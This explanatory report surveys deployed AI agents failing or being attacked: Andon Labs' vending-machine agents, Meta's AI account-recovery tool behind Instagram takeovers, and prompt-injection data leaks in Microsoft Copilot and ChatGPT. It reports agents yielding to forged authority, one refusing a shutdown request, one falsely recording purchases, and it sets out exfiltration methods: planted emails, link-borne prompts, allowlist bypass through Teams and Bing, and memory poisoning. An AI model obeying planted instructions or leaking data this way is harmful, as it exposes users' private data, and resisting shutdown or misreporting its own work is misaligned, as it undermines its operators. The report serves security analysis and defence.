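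Forged documents add apparent evidence to the claim of authority. A human shop manager who received surprising board minutes would probably phone a board member. Claudius and Cash had no register of directors to consult and no fixed channel for real orders, so the forgery was just more text to weigh against their instructions. It also let them give away snacks without seeming to disobey, since a helpful employee would go along if the owners had changed the shop's purpose.

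Andon Labs found that reminding an agent to think about profit and feasibility could counter a run of exploitative requests, but a person had to notice the problem first. One agent launched a "happy hour" and offered a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar and $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent calculated that goods costing about $493,000 would bring in $40, asked Andon for guidance, and cancelled the orders.

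### Full logs, willing tricksters

These experiments are better documented than the screenshots of shop chatbots. Andon could read almost every customer conversation, and it used other models to search the agents' reasoning and tool calls for misbehaviour. The logs connect a customer's claim to a changed price or a proposed purchase, so there is little doubt that persuasion caused many of the concessions.

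There is no attack success rate for these AI shopkeepers, because neither company has published how many attempts customers made. The closest figure is Cash's record of approvals, but it is measured against Claudius's requests for leniency. It therefore leaves out customers whom Claudius refused outright and concessions Claudius made without asking Cash.

The customers were also unusual. At the AI companies, Andon usually saw several attempts a day on each machine to fool the agent, and it accepted some loss of realism in exchange for free testing. The Journal's reporters knew that causing trouble was the point. Ordinary shoppers would try to fool the agent less often, so the losses are a poor guide to what a normal shop should expect. But these customers stood to gain mostly snacks and novelties. Someone who could make real money might prepare a better forgery and wouldn't announce the result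 on Slack.

The small stakes also make the totals hard to interpret. By late August 2025, Andon's seven machines had taken just over $14,000 in sales from more than 500 users, with no meaningful profit despite regular help from its staff. Many of the most expensive mistakes were never carried out, because people handled the final purchases. Human reviewers also stopped an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, written after a customer pretending to have a $1 million budget asked a vending machine to license algorithms. A shop that removed those checks to save on staff would operate under different and riskier conditions.

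### Later shops, and losses without tricks

By June 2026 Andon was reporting much better results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Petersson said he no longer thought humans could do much better than the agent running Anthropic's vending machine. Backlund told Latent Space that with newer models Claudius was less likely to quote prices that were too low. Andon has since begun offering its business-running software to others, so it has an interest in this account.

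Fortune ran a short independent test of a new agent, Vendo, before a conference. About 25 editors and reporters asked it to obtain supplies for the attendees and immediately tried to get it to break its rules. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana. One editor used Claude to forge a hotel letter that named senior Fortune staff and made a request look official, but Vendo rejected that too.

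This is encouraging, but it may not be a fair comparison with the Journal's board papers. Petersson's response to the refusals was about illegal goods, which even the first Claudius would not supply. A forged letter asking for free stock would be a harder test. Vendo also refused a staff member's request to shut itself down and return control to a human. The refusal may have been correct, since a customer has no right to give that order, but an operator would want to be sure that the same order from its own staff would work.

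Vendo's failure was clerical. While handling dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of orders, recorded items as bought that it hadn't bought, and ordered everything the night before the event.

Andon's larger businesses have had similar troubles. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). By September its $100,000 in starting funds had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a visiting reporter who blamed unappealing stock and revenue well below the cost of running the AI. Nobody had talked Luna into the decisions behind these losses. Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent running Andon's café there ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.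 Without the conversation logs, it would be easy to mistake purchases like these for the result of a customer's trick.

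## Meta's support assistant and 20,225 Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, criminals used a flaw in Meta's AI-assisted support tool to take over Instagram accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, took about six weeks to discover it and later reported that the breach might have affected 20,225 people. Early press reports said the criminals had fooled the chatbot, but Meta blamed a bug in other code, which would need a different fix.

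### An assistant that could reset passwords

Meta first previewed the assistant in December in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) and began releasing it widely on March 19, 2026. In the March announcement, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds. It could report scams, change privacy settings and reset passwords. Most of these actions worked only on Facebook at first, with Instagram to follow. But Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

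Login help is riskier than the other tasks because someone who is locked out can't prove who they are by logging in. The system has to accept other proof, and anyone who can fake that proof can take over the account.

The same announcement described separate AI systems for policing content. Meta wrote that in early tests they had prevented an account takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"* (Koebler, 2026) drew attention to this passage after the Instagram takeovers. The takeovers show that whatever monitoring Instagram had that spring missed a long series of unauthorised password changes, but they don't disprove Meta's claim, which was about a different system that it planned to introduce over several years.

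### How the takeovers came to light

Over the last weekend of May, users on Reddit and X reported that they had lost control of their Instagram accounts. Attackers had also taken over the Obama White House's dormant account and that of John Bentivegna, chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that both briefly displayed pro-Iranian images and messages. The cosmetics chain Sephora lost its account around the same time. Jane Wong, a security researcher who once worked at Meta, found that someone had changed her password, and saw repeated attempts to reset it.

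By then the method was circulating on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security traced the spread to May 31, when word reached several channels and pro-Iran hackers released a video of a takeover. The hackers also boasted that they had seized short usernames with a total resale value of more than $500,000. Short usernames are collectible, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* put the price of the most sought-after ones at six figures. Resale gave thieves a reason to take over many accounts less famous than the defaced ones that attracted attention.

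404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story on June 1, and TechCrunch followed the same day with *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). The attacker in one video had used a publicly viewable mailbox, and TechCrunch confirmed that Instagram's verification code had arrived there. The code's arrival shows that the conversation had an effect outside the chat window, which a screenshot would not show.

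Meta gave its own dates a few days later. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that the breach began on April 17 and that Meta discovered it on May 31, 44 days later. Meta has not explained how it found out, but the date suggests the Telegram posts alerted it to the flaw.

Some hackers may have known about the flaw for longer. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, reports that 404 Media had seen Telegram messages dating the flaw back several months, which would roughly fit the start of login help in March or earlier. The messages don't necessarily contradict Meta, since April 17 may be only the date of the first suspicious reset the company could identify.

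### What the figure of 20,225 counts

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general on June 5, explains how the company counted affected users. It included those whose password was reset through the support tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. The count included 37 users in Nebraska and, according to the Maine listing, 30 in Maine.

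Meta called 20,225 an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password and logged in may have been the real owners. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, instead wrote of "at least 20,225" people. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* used both descriptions. By Meta's account, "up to" is the correct one.

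The figure also excludes cases where an attacker reset the password but then failed at the second login step. Meta hasn't published the number of these cases or the number of attempts, so the attack's success rate can't be calculated.

An intruder could have read private messages and seen contact details, dates of birth, account activity and linked services. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed.

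### The missing check

To reset a password, a service normally sends a link to an email address the owner registered earlier and treats whoever can open that mailbox as the owner. In the Instagram takeovers, the person asking for help supplied an address with no previous connection to the account. The system sent the reset link to that address when it should have rejected the request.

The missing safeguard was a permission check that compared the two addresses and stopped the reset if they didn't match.

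In the video, the system asked for a verification code, but the code went to the email address the attacker had just supplied. Entering it correctly proved only that the attacker could read mail at that address, not that they owned the account. The attacker also reportedly disguised their location to avoid Instagram's automated protections, which react to logins from unexpected places.

No human had to approve the change either. Users who had lost accounts told 404 Media that even afterwards they could not reach a person about the problem.

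### Was the chatbot tricked?

Most press accounts treated the takeovers as a case of persuasion. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* faulted the bot for complying without verifying who was asking. An article in this week in security quoted Meta's explanation about other code, but also said that hackers had repeatedly tricked the bot. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) still blamed the chatbot on June 9, four days after Meta's notice.

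The attackers deceived Meta by asking for access to accounts that weren't theirs, but the reported requests were short and plain, with no elaborate story or attempt to override the operator's instructions. Willison (2026) thought the case barely counted as prompt injection, and blamed the way the support bot was connected to account recovery, which allowed a takeover in one step.

A real owner who had lost access to an old email account might have sent exactly the same request, which further weakens the persuasion theory. No model could have told the owner from an attacker by reading the message alone. It would have needed a fact from the account record or some other proof of identity.

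Meta's explanation fits this better. In the notice, the company wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" had left the email address unverified. A missing check would also explain why hackers could share the method as a set of steps to repeat. Persuasion tends to take longer and work less reliably, as it did with the Wall Street Journal's vending machine.

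Still, the rest of the notice does not fully support the claim that the tool "functioned as intended". Meta located the vulnerability in "an AI-assisted account recovery system", which it called High Touch Support, and took the faulty code path out of service by disabling the support tool, so the two were evidently not very separate. A recovery tool that lets strangers into people's accounts has also failed at its purpose, whichever component contains the bug.

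The notice doesn't give enough detail to establish how much the model contributed. It mentions an "AI-assisted" tool, but not a language model or a chatbot. Meta did not disclose whether the model chose where to send the link, whether it could see the registered address, or whether it was instructed to compare the two. The model failed as well if Meta relied on it to make that comparison, but if ordinary code was always supposed to do so, the model could pass on a bad request without doing anything wrong. Meta also has an interest in protecting the reputation of its AI products, although a basic fault in its password resets reflects badly on it too.

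### Schneier's broader objection

Security expert Bruce Schneier drew a broader conclusion in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026). He accepted that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but argued that many others remained and that "they cannot be blocked as a class". In his view, chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. He wrote on June 4, the day before Meta's notice, and had only the press accounts of a deceived chatbot to go on.

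The argument doesn't explain this breach well, given the facts in the notice. Code can block every request to send a reset link to an unknown address, because it compares the addresses and ignores the wording. A reader commenting under Schneier's post made a similar point that day, suggesting that the reset function should send messages only to addresses already on file and that the AI should have no direct access to the credentials used for a reset.

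Schneier's objection is much stronger for people who have lost their old email account. A strict address match would lock them out for good, so a recovery service has to accept some other evidence. If a model decides whether that evidence is sufficient, a liar can try to manipulate the decision, and blocking one false story does not block the next. These cases are slow and expensive for human staff, so a company would understandably want an assistant to handle them, but they are also the cases where the right rule is hardest to write in code.

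Human staff would not necessarily do better. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that criminals already talk support employees into giving them access to other people's accounts, and that AI bots help just as readily. But thousands of people can try the same story on a bot at once, without waiting for an employee to answer the phone.

The published evidence suggests that the surrounding code failed and that the model, at most, failed to compensate for it. A model that refused suspicious requests more often might have stopped some attackers, but the reset system would still have been able to send a link to anyone.

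### Did two-factor authentication protect accounts?

The Decoder's first story reported that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication "entirely", and Quartz (2026) also reported a bypass. Meta's notice contradicted these early reports, stating that the attackers successfully logged in only to accounts whose owners had not turned it on.

The later version is probably right. Krebs on Security reported on June 1 that the hackers who released the Telegram video said their method failed against every account with the extra login step. The hackers and Meta agreed on this, even though the hackers had good reason to exaggerate what they could do and Meta had reason to play it down. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

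The confusion may have come from the verification code in the video. Tangermann wrote that changing the email address allowed the hackers to complete two-factor authentication, which seems to mix up two codes. The code in the video confirmed a new email address during account recovery, whereas a two-factor code is used at login and depends on a method the owner set up beforehand.

One report, Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, relayed Wong's claim that someone had taken over a secondary account of hers, with a four-letter username, even though it had two-factor authentication. Meta's total can't rule this out, because the company counted only accounts without that protection. Wong knows the subject, so her claim deserves some weight, but nobody has shown that the attacker used the same method. HackingPassion, a personal blog, reasonably said that two-factor authentication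 mattered but was not a guarantee.

### What Meta switched off, and whether it worked

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday, June 1, that the company had fixed the problem. Several hacking channels on Telegram had also reported that the method no longer worked, according to Koebler. But more users reported takeovers on Tuesday. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) described members of one Telegram channel who claimed they could still exploit the chatbot and were advertising usernames for sale.

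According to Android Authority, some of them claimed that Meta's repair had only removed a button from the app and left the service behind it reachable by other means. Esther Crawford, a product director at Meta, was among those who reported losing a short username.

Meta's notice gives a different account. The company wrote that on the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the support tool and the vulnerable code path and cancelled every outstanding reset link the path had produced. It then required a security check on all potentially affected accounts and told their users to choose new passwords.

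These reports are hard to reconcile completely. Some owners may have discovered an earlier theft only on Tuesday, and thieves may have been selling usernames they already held. Stone also warned that people might receive password reset notices because of Meta's clean-up, which could have alarmed them. But these explanations don't cover every report, and thieves may have used a second method. TechCrunch cautioned that it was hard to know whether all the accounts had been taken over with the same technique. Maine's listing gives no end date for the breach.

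Switching the tool off was also only a temporary solution. On June 5 Meta was still promising to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. It is unclear whether the tool has returned. *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, shows that Meta removed descriptions of account recovery from the assistant's help page on June 26. That is consistent with a longer suspension, but the record can't show why Meta edited the page.

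Meta continued to use AI for support elsewhere. In August, *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* (Lieberman, 2026) announced that an AI assistant had become the main route to support for outside developers who build on Meta's platforms.

### Earlier warnings

No public report identifies anyone who told Meta about this flaw before May 31. The people who knew of it could sell what they stole, so they had good reason to keep quiet. Any system that depends on outsiders to report flaws has this weakness.

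Meta did have more general warnings. OWASP had listed excessive agency as a risk for language model applications since 2023, as HackingPassion pointed out. Account theft was also a familiar problem. In a lawsuit over hacked Facebook accounts, the *Class Action Complaint* (2024) cited a March 2024 letter to Meta from state attorneys general, and put the rise in takeover complaints at 270% to 740% in a single year. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had "decimated" its customer support team through layoffs, and that hacked users had nowhere to get help.

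These warnings were about stolen accounts and the lack of help afterwards. None described the missing address check, but they make the omission harder to excuse, because Meta knew that thieves wanted these accounts and account recovery was an obvious way to steal them.

### Regulators and courts

The filings in Maine and Nebraska are breach notifications, not findings that Meta broke the law. Maine's listing gives June 19 as the date for notifying users and records that Meta offered no identity theft protection. ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach* described the incident to potential claimants, but no lawsuit or regulator's inquiry over these takeovers appears to have become public by early December 2026.

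If users do sue, Meta's response to the older Facebook case suggests one likely defence. MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss US lawsuit over Facebook account hacking* (2025) quotes Meta's argument that it "does not (and could not)" guarantee uninterrupted access to accounts by contract. That argument may be less effective here, since Meta's own system sent the reset links to strangers.

Six months without a public inquiry is also a short time for such cases. Facebook's Irish subsidiary reported an earlier data breach in September 2018, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* ended in December 2024 with a reprimand and fines.

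## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data leaks repaired and found again

The Instagram thieves were using Meta's flaw before the company knew about it. In Microsoft's Copilot assistants, security researchers found the leaks first, and no public report shows criminals using them. Between June 2025 and August 2026, researchers published five reports on Copilot products, and several of the leaks relied on a weakness much like one Microsoft had already fixed elsewhere.

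### How an assistant leaks what it reads

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for companies, built into programs such as Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. To answer an employee's question, it searches the emails, chats and files that the employee can open. Microsoft also offers a consumer version, which is connected to a personal account and integrated into Windows and the Edge browser, according to Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports that more than 80 products are called Copilot. One of them, Copilot Studio, lets companies build their own agents and has also had data leaks.

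Willison calls the dangerous combination in such assistants the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. By default, Copilot can access private data and is exposed to untrusted content, since anyone can email an employee. Rehberger argues that a company can realistically enforce limits only on external communication, because there is no deterministic fix for planted instructions.

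Leaked data usually leaves through a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the full address it is requesting, and that websites commonly record these addresses. If a model has put private text into the address of an image, loading the image sends the text to whoever runs the site, and the user may see only a broken picture.

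Microsoft had known about this kind of leak for years. Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was affected, and in May of that year the company applied a fix that generally stopped the chatbot's page from loading images.

### EchoLeak: three safeguards, three gaps

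Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found the EchoLeak vulnerability in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's account. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email without any malware. Later the employee asks Copilot about something else. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions planted in the email, and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer.

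Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee only has to use Copilot as usual, without opening the email or clicking on anything. Microsoft had three safeguards that could have stopped it.

The first was a classifier meant to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. It would have flagged an email that openly ordered Copilot to ignore its rules, but Aim's email was worded as a business request to its human recipient. Such an email is hard for any classifier to detect, because much office mail consists of requests to collect and send information. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer showed the employee that an outsider had influenced it.

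The second safeguard removed external links from Copilot's answers to stop them carrying data out. But Copilot's formatting language allows more than one way to write a link, and the filter caught only the usual one. The employee would still have had to click a link that got through, so to make the attack zero-click, Aim had Copilot include an image, which the employee's program loaded automatically.

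The third safeguard allowed the browser to load images only from sites on an approved list, so a request sent straight to the attacker's server failed. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other addresses. The browser contacted this service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

The first of these safeguards relied on a model's judgement, and the other two were ordinary code. The link filter failed because it checked how a link was written instead of where it led, and the list failed because it controlled the first server contacted but not the next one. No safeguard checked whether a stranger's email should influence an answer that drew on confidential files. Reddy and Gujral count this as a breach of the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs.

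Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on June 11, the same day Microsoft released its advisory, numbered CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

EchoLeak is notable mainly because it got past several defences that Microsoft had added specifically to stop prompt injections from leaking data. Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. Aim demonstrated the leak, but nobody is known to have stolen anything with it, and Rehberger's 2023 reports had already described zero-click leaks from live chatbots.

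### Reprompt: a request hidden in a link

The data security company Varonis found the next flaw in consumer Copilot. A link to Copilot's real website could contain a prewritten request, which Copilot carried out as soon as the page opened. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that one click was enough because the request ran in the victim's logged-in session.

Here the attacker's text arrived by a new route, in the place where the user's own message would normally be. EchoLeak worked only if Copilot found a planted email. Training a model to rank instructions by source does little against the new route, because the system has already labelled the text as the user's.

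As in earlier cases, Copilot leaked private details by putting them into web addresses and fetching them. A safeguard removed such details from the first web request but not from later ones. Varonis guesses that this was a choice made for speed. The attacker's server could also reply with new instructions, so the leak could continue after the victim had closed the chat. The original link did not show what data Copilot would go on to send.

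Varonis reported the Reprompt attack to Microsoft in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Malwarebytes places the fix in Microsoft's January 2026 updates and reports no evidence of criminal use. The attack was public by January 14, when Underhill (2026) covered it in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. The Cloud Security Alliance republished the Reprompt report on March 30 as Taler (2026), *Reprompt*, which can make it look newer than it is.

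Varonis said in January that Reprompt did not affect customers of the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. That was presumably true, but the entry point Reprompt used did later affect them.

### Copirate 365: a new feature and a lasting memory

Rehberger presented his own findings, on features Microsoft had recently added, at the DEF CON security conference in Singapore. Around September or October 2025 he noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could display a small web page as a preview inside the chat. Microsoft had stripped ordinary images from these previews, but its filter missed some of the other kinds of outside content that a web page can load. The preview was also hidden until the user opened it, but this gave little protection because an attacker could plant text in a shared document telling Copilot to open it.

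The list of permitted sites failed again, for a different reason than in EchoLeak. Rehberger found that the list varied with the program Copilot was running in. It was also very long and included test systems and what looked like sites that individual employees had added. For one kind of content, it was loose enough to let Copilot contact his server directly. He concluded that such lists are not a reliable boundary for Copilot.

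A second new feature, long-term memory, could make the leak much worse. It was switched on by default, and a planted document could write to it. In one demonstration, the document stored a standing instruction to leak any password the user later pasted into Copilot. The user would have found out only by noticing a small "Memory updated" message or checking the stored memories. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory left no entry in the audit logs that companies use to investigate incidents.

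Rehberger reported the first leak on October 16, 2025. Microsoft described the memory problems as fixed in December but did not finish repairing the preview leak until March 5, 2026, 140 days after the first report. MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official entry for CVE-2026-24299, followed on March 19. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists the flaw as not exploited.

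Some of these repairs may not have fully fixed the leaks. Rehberger thinks the memory repair probably consisted of more training and more filtering of incoming text, which would make an attack less likely to work but still possible. He had also got the consumer Copilot in the Edge browser to leak its memories by opening a web page. When he tried again some months later, Copilot blocked his test document, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce the leak either. However, a differently worded document might not have been blocked.

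### SearchLeak: the same entrance, in the enterprise product

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 15, 2026) described a leak in the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Like Reprompt, it began with one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The victim never typed a request, and the Microsoft address gave tools that block suspicious websites nothing to flag.

Copilot's search box accepted text from a link and treated it as instructions to follow, not only as words to search for. This should have been safer than accepting such text in an open-ended chat, because the search box is built to find company emails, meetings and files, not to chat broadly or write at length. But the narrower role helped little, since an attacker wanted to search the victim's mail. Varonis was surprised that the method from Reprompt still worked in a product that supposedly had additional guardrails.

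Microsoft also converted Copilot's answers to plain text, so that the browser would display any formatting code instead of acting on it. But the browser displayed each answer piece by piece as it arrived, and the conversion ran only once the answer was complete. By then, the browser had already sent out the victim's data by requesting an image whose address contained it.

The last obstacle was the list of permitted sites, which blocked the attacker's server but allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches an image from whatever address it receives. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's servers passed the data to the attacker's server by trying to fetch the image. EchoLeak, which Microsoft had repaired about a year earlier, had exposed the same fault in Teams.

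Varonis notes that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by repairing any one of them. Neither Varonis nor The Next Web reports which it repaired. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything.

The attack that Varonis demonstrates in detail extracted only the title of an email. Varonis also lists salary records and acquisition plans as data at risk, and Copilot could search everything the victim was allowed to open. Even a title can do real damage if it contains a login code, which may remain valid for several minutes. The Next Web reports that Microsoft has no evidence of malicious use.

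### CoSnitch: Copilot explains its own weak point

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) returned to the consumer product in August 2026 with another attack that started with a link containing a ready-written request. Varonis explains that such a link normally only fills in the text box, and the user has to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the address removed that step. Varonis' Reprompt report had described these requests running immediately, so Microsoft had apparently added the confirmation step at some point and left a way around it.

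Varonis found the setting by questioning Copilot itself. Its researchers kept asking why a link could not run a request by itself, and turned each refusal into another question. Copilot eventually named the setting that allowed the attack while explaining why the attack would fail. A model's statements about its own design are often wrong, but the setting worked when the researchers tested it. Rehberger had similarly asked Copilot for ways to load outside content in a preview, and one of its suggestions worked.

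Data again left through web addresses that Copilot fetched, and it could include messages from a connected Gmail account. Varonis also showed that a web page could write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. Rehberger had already altered the same product's memory with an uploaded file, and Microsoft had reported that problem fixed on December 6, 2025. Varonis reported CoSnitch the same month. The published dates don't show whether the repair failed to cover web pages or Varonis ran its tests before Microsoft made the repair.

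Microsoft released its repairs on August 18, 2026, about eight months after the report. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot to stop explaining its guardrails. That change alone would have been a poor repair, because anyone who knew about the setting could still have used it. Varonis has seen no evidence of criminal use.

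In addition to these five reports, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) records a Copilot leak from March 2026 that affected the Microsoft 365 Copilot Android app and also involved injected commands. The entry lists no known exploitation.

### How severe were the flaws?

| Flaw | Product | Reported to Microsoft | Repaired | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | CVSS 9.3 |
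| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | August 2025 | January 2026 | No published score cited |
| Copirate 365 | Mainly Microsoft 365 Copilot | October 2025 | March 2026 (leak through previews) | CVSS 5.3; "critical" on Microsoft's scale |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Date not given | By June 2026 | CVSS 6.5; "critical" on Microsoft's scale |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | December 2025 | August 2026 | No published score cited |

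Microsoft called SearchLeak critical, but the flaw scored 6.5 on a separate scale, CVSS, which is in the medium range. CVSS combines fixed features of a flaw, such as how much access an attacker needs and whether the victim has to do anything. The Next Web attributes the medium score to the click that SearchLeak required. EchoLeak, which required no click, scored 9.3.

Another news report gave SearchLeak a score of 7.5, citing the US National Vulnerability Database. The Next Web checked the database entry and Microsoft's own record and found 6.5 in both. The 7.5 therefore looks like a mistake, unless the database changed its entry.

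Copirate's severity score of 5.3 probably understates what Rehberger demonstrated. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no ability to alter data, yet planted documents could alter Copilot's memory. This is probably because Rehberger filed five separate reports, while the public entry describes only the disclosure of information.

The lack of known criminal use is limited evidence that none occurred, because customers had no way to see thefts and so could hardly have reported them. Varonis writes that CoSnitch's changes to memory left no trace that security tools would flag, and Rehberger found that companies had no audit log of memory changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft runs the service and may hold better records, but the reports don't explain what it checked.

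### Closing a route or closing a type

A repair can block the route a researcher demonstrated, or it can remove the underlying weakness. Blocking the route first is sensible because customers are exposed until the company acts. But if the company stops there, attackers could still exploit the same weakness by other routes.

The clearest example of a recurring flaw in Copilot is its trust in services that forward requests. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak closed the route through Teams, but a year later SearchLeak used Bing in the same way. To fix every flaw of this type, Microsoft would have had to go through its list of trusted services and remove each one that fetches addresses supplied by strangers, or limit what those services may fetch. Varonis now recommends reviewing such lists for this reason.

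Attacks using links that carry requests also recurred after a repair. The January 2026 repair stopped Reprompt in the consumer product, but the enterprise search page still accepted instructions from a link. CoSnitch then bypassed the confirmation step in the consumer product. Microsoft already had the CoSnitch report when it released the January repair. The broader solution would be code in every Copilot that blocks any request from a link until the user approves it.

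Output filters had a related weakness. The link filter in EchoLeak and the preview filter in Copirate both removed known dangerous elements but missed others that had the same effect. Allowing only a short list of harmless elements is usually safer. The filter also has to finish before the browser displays anything, which it failed to do in SearchLeak.

Judging by the published evidence, none of Microsoft's repairs to the five flaws eliminated a whole type of flaw. Reddy and Gujral mention a change that comes closest, which reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some situations. They acknowledge that this makes the product less useful. Microsoft may also have made broader changes to its servers without announcing them, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting those.

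Reprompt affected a different product from EchoLeak and entered by a different route, so Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak was not meant to stop it. The Next Web therefore overstates the case when it writes that EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak each got past protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. The fairer criticism is that Microsoft was too slow to apply the lesson from one product to the next.

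Reddy and Gujral mainly propose marking all text that comes from outside and telling the model never to obey it. They describe this as a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text, but the model could still follow instructions in the marked text. Marking would probably reduce the number of successful attacks. Limiting where data can go would do more, because the limit would still hold after an attack on the model had succeeded.

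### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: the same sequence at OpenAI

Leaks in OpenAI's ChatGPT were also repaired and found again. In 2025 the security company Radware tested Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material for reports and can search a user's Gmail account. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a planted email made the agent take an employee's name and address from another message and send them to an outside server. The user had only asked for a report on the day's emails.

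The victim's browser requested the image in EchoLeak, but in ShadowLeak the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen it by monitoring its own network. ChatGPT limited which sites it would load images from, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

The agent refused blunt requests to send personal data, and it sometimes looked up a suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware overcame this resistance by falsely claiming authority and urgency, much as customers had done with Anthropic's shopkeeper. Further protection seemed to block personal data sent in readable form, but it did not detect the same data once the model had encoded it.

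Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of the final version of its attack. OpenAI's 2026 article on resisting prompt injection reproduces an email that closely matches one Radware published, and reports that it worked in 50% of tests. Neither gives the number of attempts, and they may have tested different versions of the email or of the agent. Even a 50% success rate would be alarming, because the attack only requires sending an email.

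Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, through the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, which passed it to OpenAI the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on September 3. The company told The Record that it welcomed such research because "it helps us improve".

The repair let ChatGPT open a web address only in the exact form it had received, which should have made it impossible to attach stolen data. On September 26, about three weeks after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported a way around this. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that an attacker could supply many fixed addresses in advance and use planted instructions to control which ones ChatGPT opened. ChatGPT then leaked information through its choice of addresses, without altering any of them.

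A second repair had a similar gap. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read a planted memory first and then open the attacker's email. This let the attack repeat in every new conversation. Radware also showed how the attack might spread, by collecting addresses from the victim's inbox and sending each one the same email. In another test, Radware altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

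OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on December 16, 2025. Radware published its report on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware's two reports describe demonstrations and mention no criminal use.

### A broader repair, and what remains open

Later in January, OpenAI described a defence against this type of leak. Its agents can open a web address automatically only if an independent crawler, a program that indexes public web pages, has already found that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so its index is unlikely to include an address containing a user's private data. If the address is not in the index, ChatGPT tries another source or warns the user before opening it.

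This check does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is. It also checks the exact address instead of trusting everything on a familiar site, which avoids a weakness of permitted-site lists. OpenAI points out that a trusted site can forward a visitor to an untrusted one, which is close to what happened with Teams and Bing.

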